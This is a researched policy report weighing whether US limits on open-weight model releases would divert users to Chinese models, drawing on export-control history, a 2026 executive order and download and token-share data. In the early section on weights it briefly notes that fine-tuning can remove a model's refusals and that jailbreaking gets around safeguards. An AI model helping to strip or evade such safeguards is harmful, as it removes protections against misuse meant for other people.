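# Whether restricting US open-weight releases would drive users to Chinese models

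## Open-weight models and what a US restriction could cover

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. American, French and Chinese companies publish such models. US policymakers have debated limiting American releases for several years, mainly because they worry that criminals or hostile states could use the models for hacking or to make weapons. Opponents of a limit reply that users would switch to Chinese models with weaker safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. No such limit has ever been in force, so there is no direct evidence of how users would respond. Their response would depend a good deal on what the rule took away from them.

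### Weights, services and derivatives

A language model is essentially a very large formula. It takes in text, broken into words or pieces of words called tokens, and computes how likely each possible next token is. The weights are the billions of numbers in that formula, and the largest models have more than a trillion. During training, software runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. The weights are fixed when training ends. Anyone with the file of weights, a fairly short program to run it and enough computing hardware can then run the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

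With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on machines that the developer or a partner controls, and users send text and receive replies over the internet. The developer can log and screen requests, block accounts, and change the model or switch it off, none of which it can do with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through cloud companies that host the models and charge by the token. But these hosts don't need the developer's ongoing permission to serve each customer, and a customer who leaves one host can use the same model on another.

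"Open-weight" requires less disclosure than "open source" in the strict sense. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the developer of an open-weight model need not publish the training data, the complete code or the training process.

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might use clinical notes, and a software firm might use its own code. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did. It can also remove a model's tendency to refuse requests, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) lists it with jailbreaking (writing prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse) as a way around built-in safeguards.

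A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting a published one. Derivatives can be hard to classify by country because the developer and the base model may come from different countries. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released smaller models alongside its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. It had used R1's output to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and of Llama, which comes from the American company Meta.

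The main American families are Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, describes Nvidia as a top US developer of open-weight models. In France, Mistral AI publishes models under its own name. The most important Chinese families are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models of the same name, Moonshot AI's Kimi, and GLM from Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. Several of these companies also sell closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, so a rule against publishing weights could leave much of what they offer in place.

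### Why a restriction acts only on future releases

Nobody can recall published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says that "once model weights are published, developers lose control." Within days of a popular release, there are copies on public repositories, company servers and private drives in many countries. The developer can do little more than take down its own page.

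The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the US government, reached the same view two years earlier. In its *Recommendations* of July 2024, it warned that once a capability appears in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove it completely from circulation. Restrictions therefore work best before any open-weight model with the capability is released. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when leading closed models gain a capability and when open-weight models match it. A foreign release ends that period just as an American one does.

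NTIA noted that the government could order platforms that distribute models to keep restricted weights off their sites. That would make older American models harder to find, which might matter for casual users, but it would not affect copies people already have.

On the first day of a US restriction, nobody would have to stop using the models they already had, whether that meant Llama or gpt-oss running on a company's own servers or derivatives of them. The loss would grow over time, as the last American models published before the rule aged and developers elsewhere released newer ones. A displaced user is someone who would have used a new American open-weight model but cannot because of the rule. The number of displaced users would depend on how much better the newer foreign models were than the old American ones, and on how much of that improvement each user needed.

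### Forms a restriction could take

For the purposes of the substitution argument, a US restriction is any rule that stops American developers from publishing model weights or makes them delay publication. Such rules vary widely in strength, but they all leave existing weights in circulation and do not bind developers abroad. On the second point, NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* concedes that if other capable countries do not impose similar restrictions, the risks persist whatever the United States does.

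NTIA distinguished two kinds of ban on publishing a model. The stricter one keeps the model from the public altogether, including through a hosted service. The milder one forbids sharing the weights but lets the developer offer the model as a service. Under the milder ban, people who only want answers from a good American model can still get them, but people who need the weights cannot. They may need them because their data cannot leave the building, for example, or because they want to alter the model more deeply than a service allows. NTIA also described less restrictive arrangements. In structured access, the government or the developer decides who may run or fine-tune a model and for what purpose. In a staged release, the developer gradually widens access while watching for harm. A university laboratory might easily get access under such a scheme while a two-person start-up in Jakarta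 might not, so the displaced group would be smaller than under a ban and made up of different kinds of users.

**An export licence requirement** would formally restrict only transfers to foreigners, but developers cannot distinguish foreigners from Americans on a public download page. According to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

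Khawam recounts a recent precedent involving closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. A developer who posts weights for anonymous download doesn't even have user accounts to check, as Anthropic did, so a licence requirement that covered publication would probably work as a ban.

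The effect of **government review before release** depends on whether the reviewer can refuse approval. If every review ends in approval, users wait some weeks for a model, and few would rebuild their systems around a foreign one in the meantime. A reviewer with the power to refuse can ban individual models. Review doesn't restrict models that pass it, and a voluntary scheme also doesn't restrict models that developers choose not to submit.

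**A capability threshold** determines which models a ban, licence or review applies to and leaves those below it unrestricted. The threshold is hard to set. The US government's 2023 definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the category NTIA was studying, referred to tens of billions of parameters. NTIA pointed out that Llama 3 8B fell below that size but outperformed the older Llama 2 70B, which met it, on a number of benchmarks. Size is also a poor guide to harm, since people generate sexual abuse imagery with models of well under 10 billion parameters. A threshold based on measured ability stays useful for longer but requires testing. A high threshold of either kind would displace only users who need the strongest models, and a great deal of everyday work runs on small ones.

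**Developer liability.** A liability rule would let injured people sue, or a regulator impose fines, when a published model contributes to harm. Publishing would remain legal, and each developer would decide whether it was worth the legal risk, which makes the effect of this kind of rule the hardest to predict. Since anyone can fine-tune the safeguards away, a developer might have to answer for changes it never saw, unless the law excused it. A company the size of Meta or Google could decide that a free product is not worth the lawsuits, while a small laboratory with little to lose keeps publishing. A duty of care is similar. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects bans on open models, foreign or domestic, but would require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Such a rule counts as a US restriction here only to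 the extent that it leads developers to withhold weights or release them late.

Any compulsory restriction would also face a legal challenge. Several organisations told NTIA that publishing weights is speech under the First Amendment, though other lawyers disagree. Some courts have held that publishing source code is speech. NTIA thought existing export law or a new act of Congress could authorise restrictions, but did not examine the question in detail.

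### The policy record to December 2026

NTIA's 2024 report recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the option of restricting future classes of models.

The first US export control on model weights came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued it as part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". BIS exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish them without a licence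 outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since restricting them would achieve little when a better model was freely available.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. A year later the rule was still law. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (GAO, 2026), a decision issued on 12 May by Congress's audit agency, found that Commerce had yet to take the steps needed to rescind it. Commerce formally repealed it in November 2026 (91 FR 74970, cited in Gayed, 2026). The new rule that replaced it was published and took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a measure on remote access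 to advanced chips and did not mention model weights in its announcement. The repeal made no practical difference to open-weight developers, because the old control had never applied to published weights.

By then attention had moved to reviewing new models before release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any authority to require licensing or preclearance for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models. It does not distinguish between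 open and closed models.

The framework that officials wrote to carry out the order, which they previewed to leading AI companies on 4 August, does distinguish between open and closed models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, cited people familiar with the matter who said that voluntary testing would apply only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that American open-weight models were exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exemption.

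The exemption for open-weight models may not be permanent. According to Mitchell's sources, officials at the same meeting said that extending the framework to these models was under consideration. Xinhua, citing American press reports, added that exempt models might be reviewed later if their capabilities jumped. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that, under the framework's text, nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. But that assurance doesn't cover review before release, which is the only kind that could keep weights from spreading.

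An extension to open-weight models could also restrict releases more than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, contrasts the order's disclaimer with later events. Ten days after the signing, the government issued the export directive against Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. These events support the Center's claim of de facto licensing for the strongest closed models. For open-weight models, they only suggest how a review might work if officials included them. If it followed the GPT-5.6 pattern, users would wait weeks longer for a release.

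The framework's text remained secret through the autumn, although more than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the administration had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the administration has extended it to open weights, though a quiet change is hard to rule out while the text is unpublished. On the public record, American developers remain free to publish weights without federal review. Officials have been handling proposals to limit Americans' use of Chinese models outside the framework.

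## The argument that restriction would send users to Chinese models

The case against a US restriction usually appears in a sentence or two. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, from August 2026, has one of the clearest versions: shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow Chinese progress and "would redirect the global spread of open AI toward Chinese models." Several separate claims have to hold for that to happen, and for it to matter:

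1. A US restriction removes models that people would have used.
2. Those people still want open weights, and won't settle for a closed service or for nothing.
3. The best open weights left to them are Chinese.
4. Chinese developers keep publishing, and people outside China can keep downloading what they publish.
5. Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the American models they replace, or serve Beijing's interests in some other way.
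6. So the restriction makes the world less safe, or the United States less influential.

### What each conclusion needs

The conclusions about safety and influence depend on different premises. The conclusion that restriction would make the world less safe requires all of the first five premises, including the fifth in its first form, that Chinese models have weaker safeguards in ways that still matter after someone downloads them. Restriction would also presumably prevent some harm, because some people would have misused the American models, so users who switch would have to add more harm than that.

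The conclusion about influence does not depend on Chinese models having weaker safeguards. A Chinese model that refused every dangerous request would still take users from American developers. But the conclusion does assume that use leads to influence, and with open weights it is not obvious how. A firm that runs Qwen on its own server pays Alibaba nothing, and Alibaba can't switch the model off. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, suggests one link. Western startups and researchers build on each new Chinese release, so if the releases stopped, their products would keep running but fall behind. The August article in Just Security adds commercial returns and lasting influence over technical standards. If displaced users chose models from the French company Mistral instead, American influence would still shrink, but China's would not grow.

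Opponents also use some of the same premises to argue more modestly that a restriction would be futile. One example is NTIA's warning that the risks persist if other capable countries don't restrict weights. This argument requires only that people who would misuse the weights can still get Chinese ones of similar ability, whatever hospitals and software firms do. That would be a good reason not to impose a restriction, but it wouldn't show that a restriction increases the danger.

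### How the argument developed in 2024

*Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the report on open-weight models that NTIA released on 30 July 2024 (NTIA 2024), makes a cautious form of the argument. It says that developing countries with access to American open models may use models from "countries of concern" less, or not at all. NTIA also thought that foreign governments and companies might not build their own models if they could have American ones. But the chapter also warns that rivals could build on American weights, saving the cost of training and getting round US limits on chip exports. NTIA did not weigh the two effects against each other, and it called the extra risk from foreign military use unknown.

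Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a different case the same month in an essay accompanying a new Llama release. TIME reported that he argued a world of closed models would leave a few big companies and America's "geopolitical adversaries" with the leading models, while startups, universities and small businesses missed out. China benefits in this scenario, but the displaced users go without instead of switching to Chinese models. Meta had an interest in the argument, since Zuckerberg wanted its models to become the industry standard and resented Apple's control over what Meta could build for the iPhone.

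ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, compared his essay with one by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Altman also described a contest between American-led and authoritarian AI, but he wanted rules on which chips, training data and code could go into data centres abroad.

By November 2024 the argument was close to its present form. Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said this showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could in effect have stopped American developers from releasing open weights. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, an article in Just Security, replied that policymakers should ask whose models the world would rely on. The Llama model dated from early 2023, and China already had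 models that matched some American releases. On this view, limits on American releases would deny China little and give it a large part of the world market. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, posted the article's opening on its site on 7 November.

Shortly before President Trump's second term began, Ben Brooks and Michelle Fang wrote in *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy*, published in The Hill, that restricting open models would leave "a vacuum for Chinese AI labs to fill." They said this mattered beyond market share because Chinese law requires models to follow Communist Party doctrine, and Alibaba's models showed signs of political censorship. They acknowledged that some countries might respond by building their own models. Brooks had led public policy at Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Fang worked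 for Cerebras, an AI computing firm.

### The July 2026 letter and the articles that followed

The dispute intensified again in July 2026, when Chinese open-weight models had come close to the best American ones. On 12 July, Lambert's *6 months to live for open models* (2026) warned that policy action could make open models "a permanent second class citizen." Ten days later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights.

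On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a joint letter defending open weights. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign.

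Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains very little of the substitution argument, though people often treat the letter as an endorsement of it, and never names China. Most of the letter concerns benefits at home: startups can build on a model without paying to train one, customers avoid dependence on a single supplier, and defenders against hackers can run capable models themselves. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are difficult to trace. They come closest to the substitution argument in a request to avoid premature restrictions that "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas." That is a prediction about where developers will work. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* (2024) made a similar one, that restrictions could push investment and talent into more permissive countries, and neither passage predicts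 which models displaced users would download.

The letter also doesn't specify which policy it opposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read it as a response to reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese models. The August article in Just Security is about American developers' freedom to publish. "Restrictions on open models" covers both, but only a ban on Chinese models would prevent law-abiding American firms from switching to them.

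In *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) described what the first signatories stood to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and in March it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out computing power for open models and did not want to depend on one closed supplier. Free models from Meta make it harder for closed rivals to charge high subscription prices. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back startups that mostly cannot afford to train large models.

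OpenAI and Anthropic had the opposite interest. Both were preparing to go public with businesses built on closed models, and Axios noted that developers of closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights. OpenAI signed the letter anyway, though signing committed it to very little. Mistral's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, because a restriction on American developers alone would remove some of its competitors.

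The August articles predict more directly where users would go. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems inside the United States and cede leadership in open models to other countries. It also argues that people everywhere will adopt the best models, wherever they were made, unless trade barriers stop them. If so, the United States would lose users by restricting open models only where those models would have matched or beaten the Chinese ones.

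*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi won't wait for Washington to settle its access policies and will use what is available, which is increasingly Chinese. Its idea of restriction is broad, though, and includes export controls on closed models and even official rhetoric that treats openness as suspicious.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August in a 6,500-word essay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that he opposed limits on foreign open models and wanted Washington to remove "hurdles" for American ones. Meta released a family of small open models the same day and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. According to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*, flexible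 rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The main objections

**Displaced users might choose closed or older American models.** Caleb Withers of CNAS noted in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun selling cheaper, faster versions of their closed models, which eroded a traditional advantage of open weights.

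Some opponents of restriction also predict that it would push users toward closed models. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warns that startups would be pushed "toward a handful of proprietary APIs", meaning paid access to closed models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, argues that restriction would entrench the leading laboratories. Both warnings are in tension with the claim that users would switch to Chinese models. Some users could go each way, but the more that move to closed American models such as GPT, the fewer are left to switch to Chinese ones such as Qwen.

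The usual reply is that many people cannot use a closed service. Just Security's August article mentions governments, universities and startups that can't afford to depend entirely on expensive proprietary systems, and Brooks and Fang mention organisations with confidential data. But those users could also keep the American weights they have, at least until newer foreign models became sufficiently better.

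**A restriction would displace few users if most people who want open weights already use Chinese models.** Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened the gap, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Lambert defends open models, and others who do so tend to treat the Chinese lead as a reason to support American releases. Their view has some merit, because current usage doesn't show how many people would choose a future American model. A restriction would displace many users if Meta's promised weights and Nvidia's $26 billion produced models that people preferred to Qwen. If the new American models disappointed, it would displace very few, but it would also prevent little misuse of them.

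A restriction might cover only the most dangerous models. Withers suggested that, while the American lead lasted, the United States could encourage the spread of models near or slightly ahead of their Chinese equivalents and hold back the most advanced ones. Most users would still have an American open model at least as good as anything from China. Users who wanted the withheld abilities would find no equal substitute. NTIA expected targeted restrictions to have fewer drawbacks than broad ones.

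In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (27 July 2026), Amodei rejects a ban on open weights and calls for mandatory safety tests before release for all models above a capability threshold, open or closed. Less capable models would be exempt.

Withers wrote when the American lead was larger. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, is not far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As the gap narrows, fewer American models have abilities that published Chinese models lack.

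**A restriction may still improve safety even where users switch to Chinese models.** Withers argued that adversaries gain disproportionately from open releases, because countries with weaker models can build on stronger foreign ones, and noted that leading Chinese laboratories had copied Llama's architecture and training process. If Chinese developers still learn from American weights, a restriction would make the Chinese substitutes somewhat worse. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, an AI safety group, told TIME that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI and yet "his solution is to just give it to them for free." Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, added that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power.

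The other part is arithmetic. Let *a* be the average harm per displaced user had the American model been available, *c* the harm if that user moves to a Chinese model, and *o* the harm if the user does anything else. With a diversion ratio *d*, the share of displaced users who move to Chinese models, a restriction increases harm among these users only if

*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *o* > *a*.

Suppose that Chinese models are twice as harmful per user as American ones and that the other options do no harm. The restriction would then do net harm only if more than half of the displaced users switched to Chinese models. If the other options were half as harmful as the American models, that threshold would fall to one third. If Chinese models were no more harmful than American ones, the restriction's benefit would at worst be canceled, even if every displaced user switched to them. These numbers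 are illustrative, and averages can mislead because a few malicious users may cause most of the harm and may also be the most willing to switch.

Amodei thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed models, and that it makes no difference whether they come from China or elsewhere. That would put *a* and *c* close together for someone who intends to strip out the safeguards. But he also accepts that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it, which concedes much of the futility argument. Anthropic sells closed models, and Amodei denies that he aims to protect them from competition.

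### What evidence would test the premises

| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A restriction removes models people would have used | American developers have strong open models ready to publish, and their recent releases found many users | Developers already keep their best models closed, or few people adopt the open ones |
| 2. Displaced users still want open weights | Users need to keep data in-house or alter the model, and stay with open weights when closed services get cheaper | Users move back and forth between open and closed models as prices change |
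| 3. The best remaining open weights are Chinese | Chinese models beat Mistral's and older American ones on users' own tasks, at sizes they can run | Other models are good enough for most work, or buyers refuse Chinese models whatever their quality |
| 4. Chinese developers keep publishing | Leading laboratories go on releasing their strongest models under permissive licences | Beijing limits exports, laboratories keep their best models closed, or other governments block downloads |
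| 5. Chinese models have weaker safeguards or serve Beijing | Testers find a gap between models of similar age and ability, and it persists in derivatives | The gap disappears in a like-for-like comparison, or after ordinary fine-tuning |
| 6. The world is less safe, or the US less influential | Misuse rises after users switch, or sales and technical standards follow the models | Misuse falls overall, or heavy use of Chinese models brings China little revenue or leverage |

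The best evidence for the first three premises would come from a sudden loss of American models while the Chinese ones stayed the same, because users' next choices would show fairly directly what they regarded as a substitute. Ordinary adoption trends are weaker evidence, since people may have moved to Qwen only because it improved, while new Llama models were still available. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of use, because an automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times and a company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

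## How users moved from Mistral and Llama to Qwen and DeepSeek

Developers who adapted open-weight models in late 2023 mostly started from a Mistral model. By the summer of 2024 Llama was their most common choice, and Qwen has since replaced it. If developers moved to a better model each time, that would support the view of Brookings and others that people adopt the best model wherever it comes from. It would also give some evidence for the prediction that restricting US releases would drive users to Chinese models, although American developers were free to release open-weight models throughout this period.

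*The ATOM Report* has the fullest account of these changes. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026 and assigned each to the country or region where its developer is headquartered. The report grew out of Lambert's campaign for American open models, but its raw figures come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and OpenRouter, which passes requests from apps to hundreds of open and closed models.

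### How analysts measure use

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files, so automated requests inflate the totals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automated tests download OPT-125M, a tiny old model that hardly anyone uses.

Downloads can also understate use. In a discussion on Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, one participant noted that a single download of Kimi K2 by a cloud provider could represent far more use than thousands of hobbyists trying a small Qwen model. Hugging Face doesn't break down downloads by location, so outsiders can't tell how many of Qwen's are American. Its figures also exclude downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

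Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are better evidence that someone deliberately chose a model. Developers who publish a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face can tag the base model they started from, and Lambert and Brand counted these tags. They left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. But a hospital or bank that fine-tunes a model on its own records has little reason to publish the result, so the count probably overrepresents hobbyists, researchers and small companies. The count also includes spam, which Lambert and Brand say caused most of the spike in June 2024, when Qwen first became the most popular base model.

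Token share, the fraction of a hosting service's text that a given model processes, is closer to actual use. The usual source is OpenRouter, whose customers are not typical. According to Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a disproportionate amount of its traffic comes from apps for programming and for role-play with invented characters. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's figures but decided against it because they thought its range of models and users was too narrow and the figures were skewed towards models that people cannot reach through another paid service.

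The series that OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand is also limited to the ten most-used open models each month, so it counts all others as zero. Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that open-weight models accounted for only about 15% of the dollars spent on OpenRouter, roughly a third of their share of tokens.

### From Mistral 7B to Qwen3.5

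Mistral's early lead came from two models, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. In December 2023, developers built 57% of new derivatives on Mistral's models. Mistral kept releasing models, but by February 2026 Europe's total share had fallen to 4%.

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July. Lambert and Brand credit their success to a permissive licence and a range of sizes. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August. A month later Alibaba released Qwen 2.5, which Lambert and Brand call pivotal because it took share of new derivatives from both Llama and the older Mistral models. But Llama remained ahead in downloads into early 2025.

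DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter peaked that month at 37.4%. By June, V3 and R1 together accounted for 75.6% of those tokens, and by August Meta's share was zero.

In April 2025, between those dates, Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen 3. The first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, had 109 billion and 400 billion weights, far too many for the ordinary graphics cards that people used to run Llama 3.1 8B. Meta also drew criticism because the version of Maverick it entered in Arena, a public ranking of models, was tuned for conversation and was not the version it released. Llama 4 was never widely used. In May 2026, Lambert and Brand listed the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, and the lists included sixteen older Llama models but no Llama 4 models.

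Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls 2025 "the end of Llama". Meta's token share on OpenRouter had peaked three months before Llama 4 came out, so the decline there began before that release. Llama 4 seems to have failed to win back users who had begun to prefer DeepSeek.

The Chinese companies released many more models in July 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, listed seven notable releases that month from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, and had become convinced that "the best available open weight models now come from the Chinese AI labs". At the end of the month, Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads. Qwen alone passed Llama in September, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million.

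The gap then grew quickly. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and American models had 723 million. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, almost twice Llama's 476 million. Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The February figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. For most of the previous year, Qwen's share was at or somewhat above 40%.

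### Whether use followed quality

Lambert and Brand used two measures of quality. The first was ratings from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The second was an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis that combines scores on standard tests. On both measures, the best Chinese open model was ahead of the best American one from late 2024. On Arena, the Chinese lead began that December with DeepSeek V3 and had lasted through January 2026.

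| Measure of use | Turning point | Timing relative to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New derivatives | Qwen's share began its sustained rise after Qwen 2.5 came out in September 2024 | Up to three months earlier |
| OpenRouter tokens | Meta peaked in January 2025, and DeepSeek reached 75.6% in June | One to six months later |
| Downloads by country | Chinese models passed American ones in late July 2025 | Seven months later |
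| Downloads by family | Qwen passed Llama in September 2025 | Nine months later |

Token share is the measure that best fits the idea that use follows quality. A customer of a hosting service can often change models by editing one line of code, so a better model can gain users within days. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied about 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. It found that use of open models jumped when companies released strong ones such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and stayed high after the first weeks, which suggests that customers weren't just trying them out. Several of the researchers work for OpenRouter, and the others work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor that has publicly defended open weights.

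Derivatives fit this pattern less well, because Qwen's rise began before China had the best open model. Model size is probably the reason. The DeepSeek models that took the lead on Arena have 671 billion weights, which very few people can afford to fine-tune. Someone adapting a model on a single machine needs the best one with perhaps 7 billion weights, and Qwen 2.5 came in many small sizes. In February 2026, Chinese models together had 70% of new derivatives, only one percentage point more than Qwen alone, so DeepSeek's success on Arena and OpenRouter had led to almost no derivatives of its own models.

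The seven-month delay in downloads is partly an effect of counting cumulative totals, which change slowly. American models led by 80 million total downloads in March 2025, and Chinese models led by 23 million at the start of August, so Chinese models gained about 20 million more downloads a month than American ones. They must have overtaken American models in monthly downloads well before they did in total downloads, possibly in the spring. The real delay after December 2024 was probably a few months.

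Lambert and Brand also changed their method at about the time of the crossover. Up to 10 July 2025, they had daily figures for six large developers and removed abnormal spikes from them. From August, they added unfiltered figures from their own daily count, which covers many more companies. The late July crossover doesn't depend much on this change, but the gap's later growth to 428 million might, if automated downloads of small Qwen models make up part of it.

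Chinese models led by less in quality than in use. Lambert and Brand think that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choosing an open model tend to pick the best one available. That is plausible, but Alibaba also released models often and in many sizes. Google released Gemma 2 in July 2024 and Gemma 3 in March 2025, but neither release did much to help Google keep up with Qwen's growth. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models that stopped improving tended to lose share to ones with frequent updates.

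That last finding is the most relevant to a US restriction, which would stop American open models from improving while Chinese developers carried on. On this evidence, American models would lose share on hosting services within months, but only if someone else released better models at the sizes people use. Those models need not be Chinese, as Mistral, a French company, led when it had the best small model.

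### Switching and growth

A falling share doesn't mean that anyone left. Suppose 100 people use Llama and 50 use Qwen. If 300 newcomers arrive and 250 of them choose Qwen, Llama's share falls from two thirds to one third while its users increase from 100 to 150. The market for open models has grown fast enough for something like this to have happened. Lambert and Brand's regional totals rose sixfold between March 2025 and March 2026:

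| Developer's region | Downloads to March 2025 | Downloads to March 2026 | Added in the year | Share of added downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 1,053 million | 62% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 546 million | 32% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 98 million | 6% |

American models still gained three times as many downloads in that year as in the previous 16 months. The totals would look the same whether existing Llama users had switched to Qwen or had all stayed while most newcomers chose Qwen.

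OpenRouter was growing even faster. Fradkin recorded a rise from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to over 250 billion in April, as Meta's share was beginning to fall. If traffic to open models grew at the same rate and Llama's traffic stayed constant, Llama's share would have dropped from 37.4% to about 7.5% without any customers leaving.

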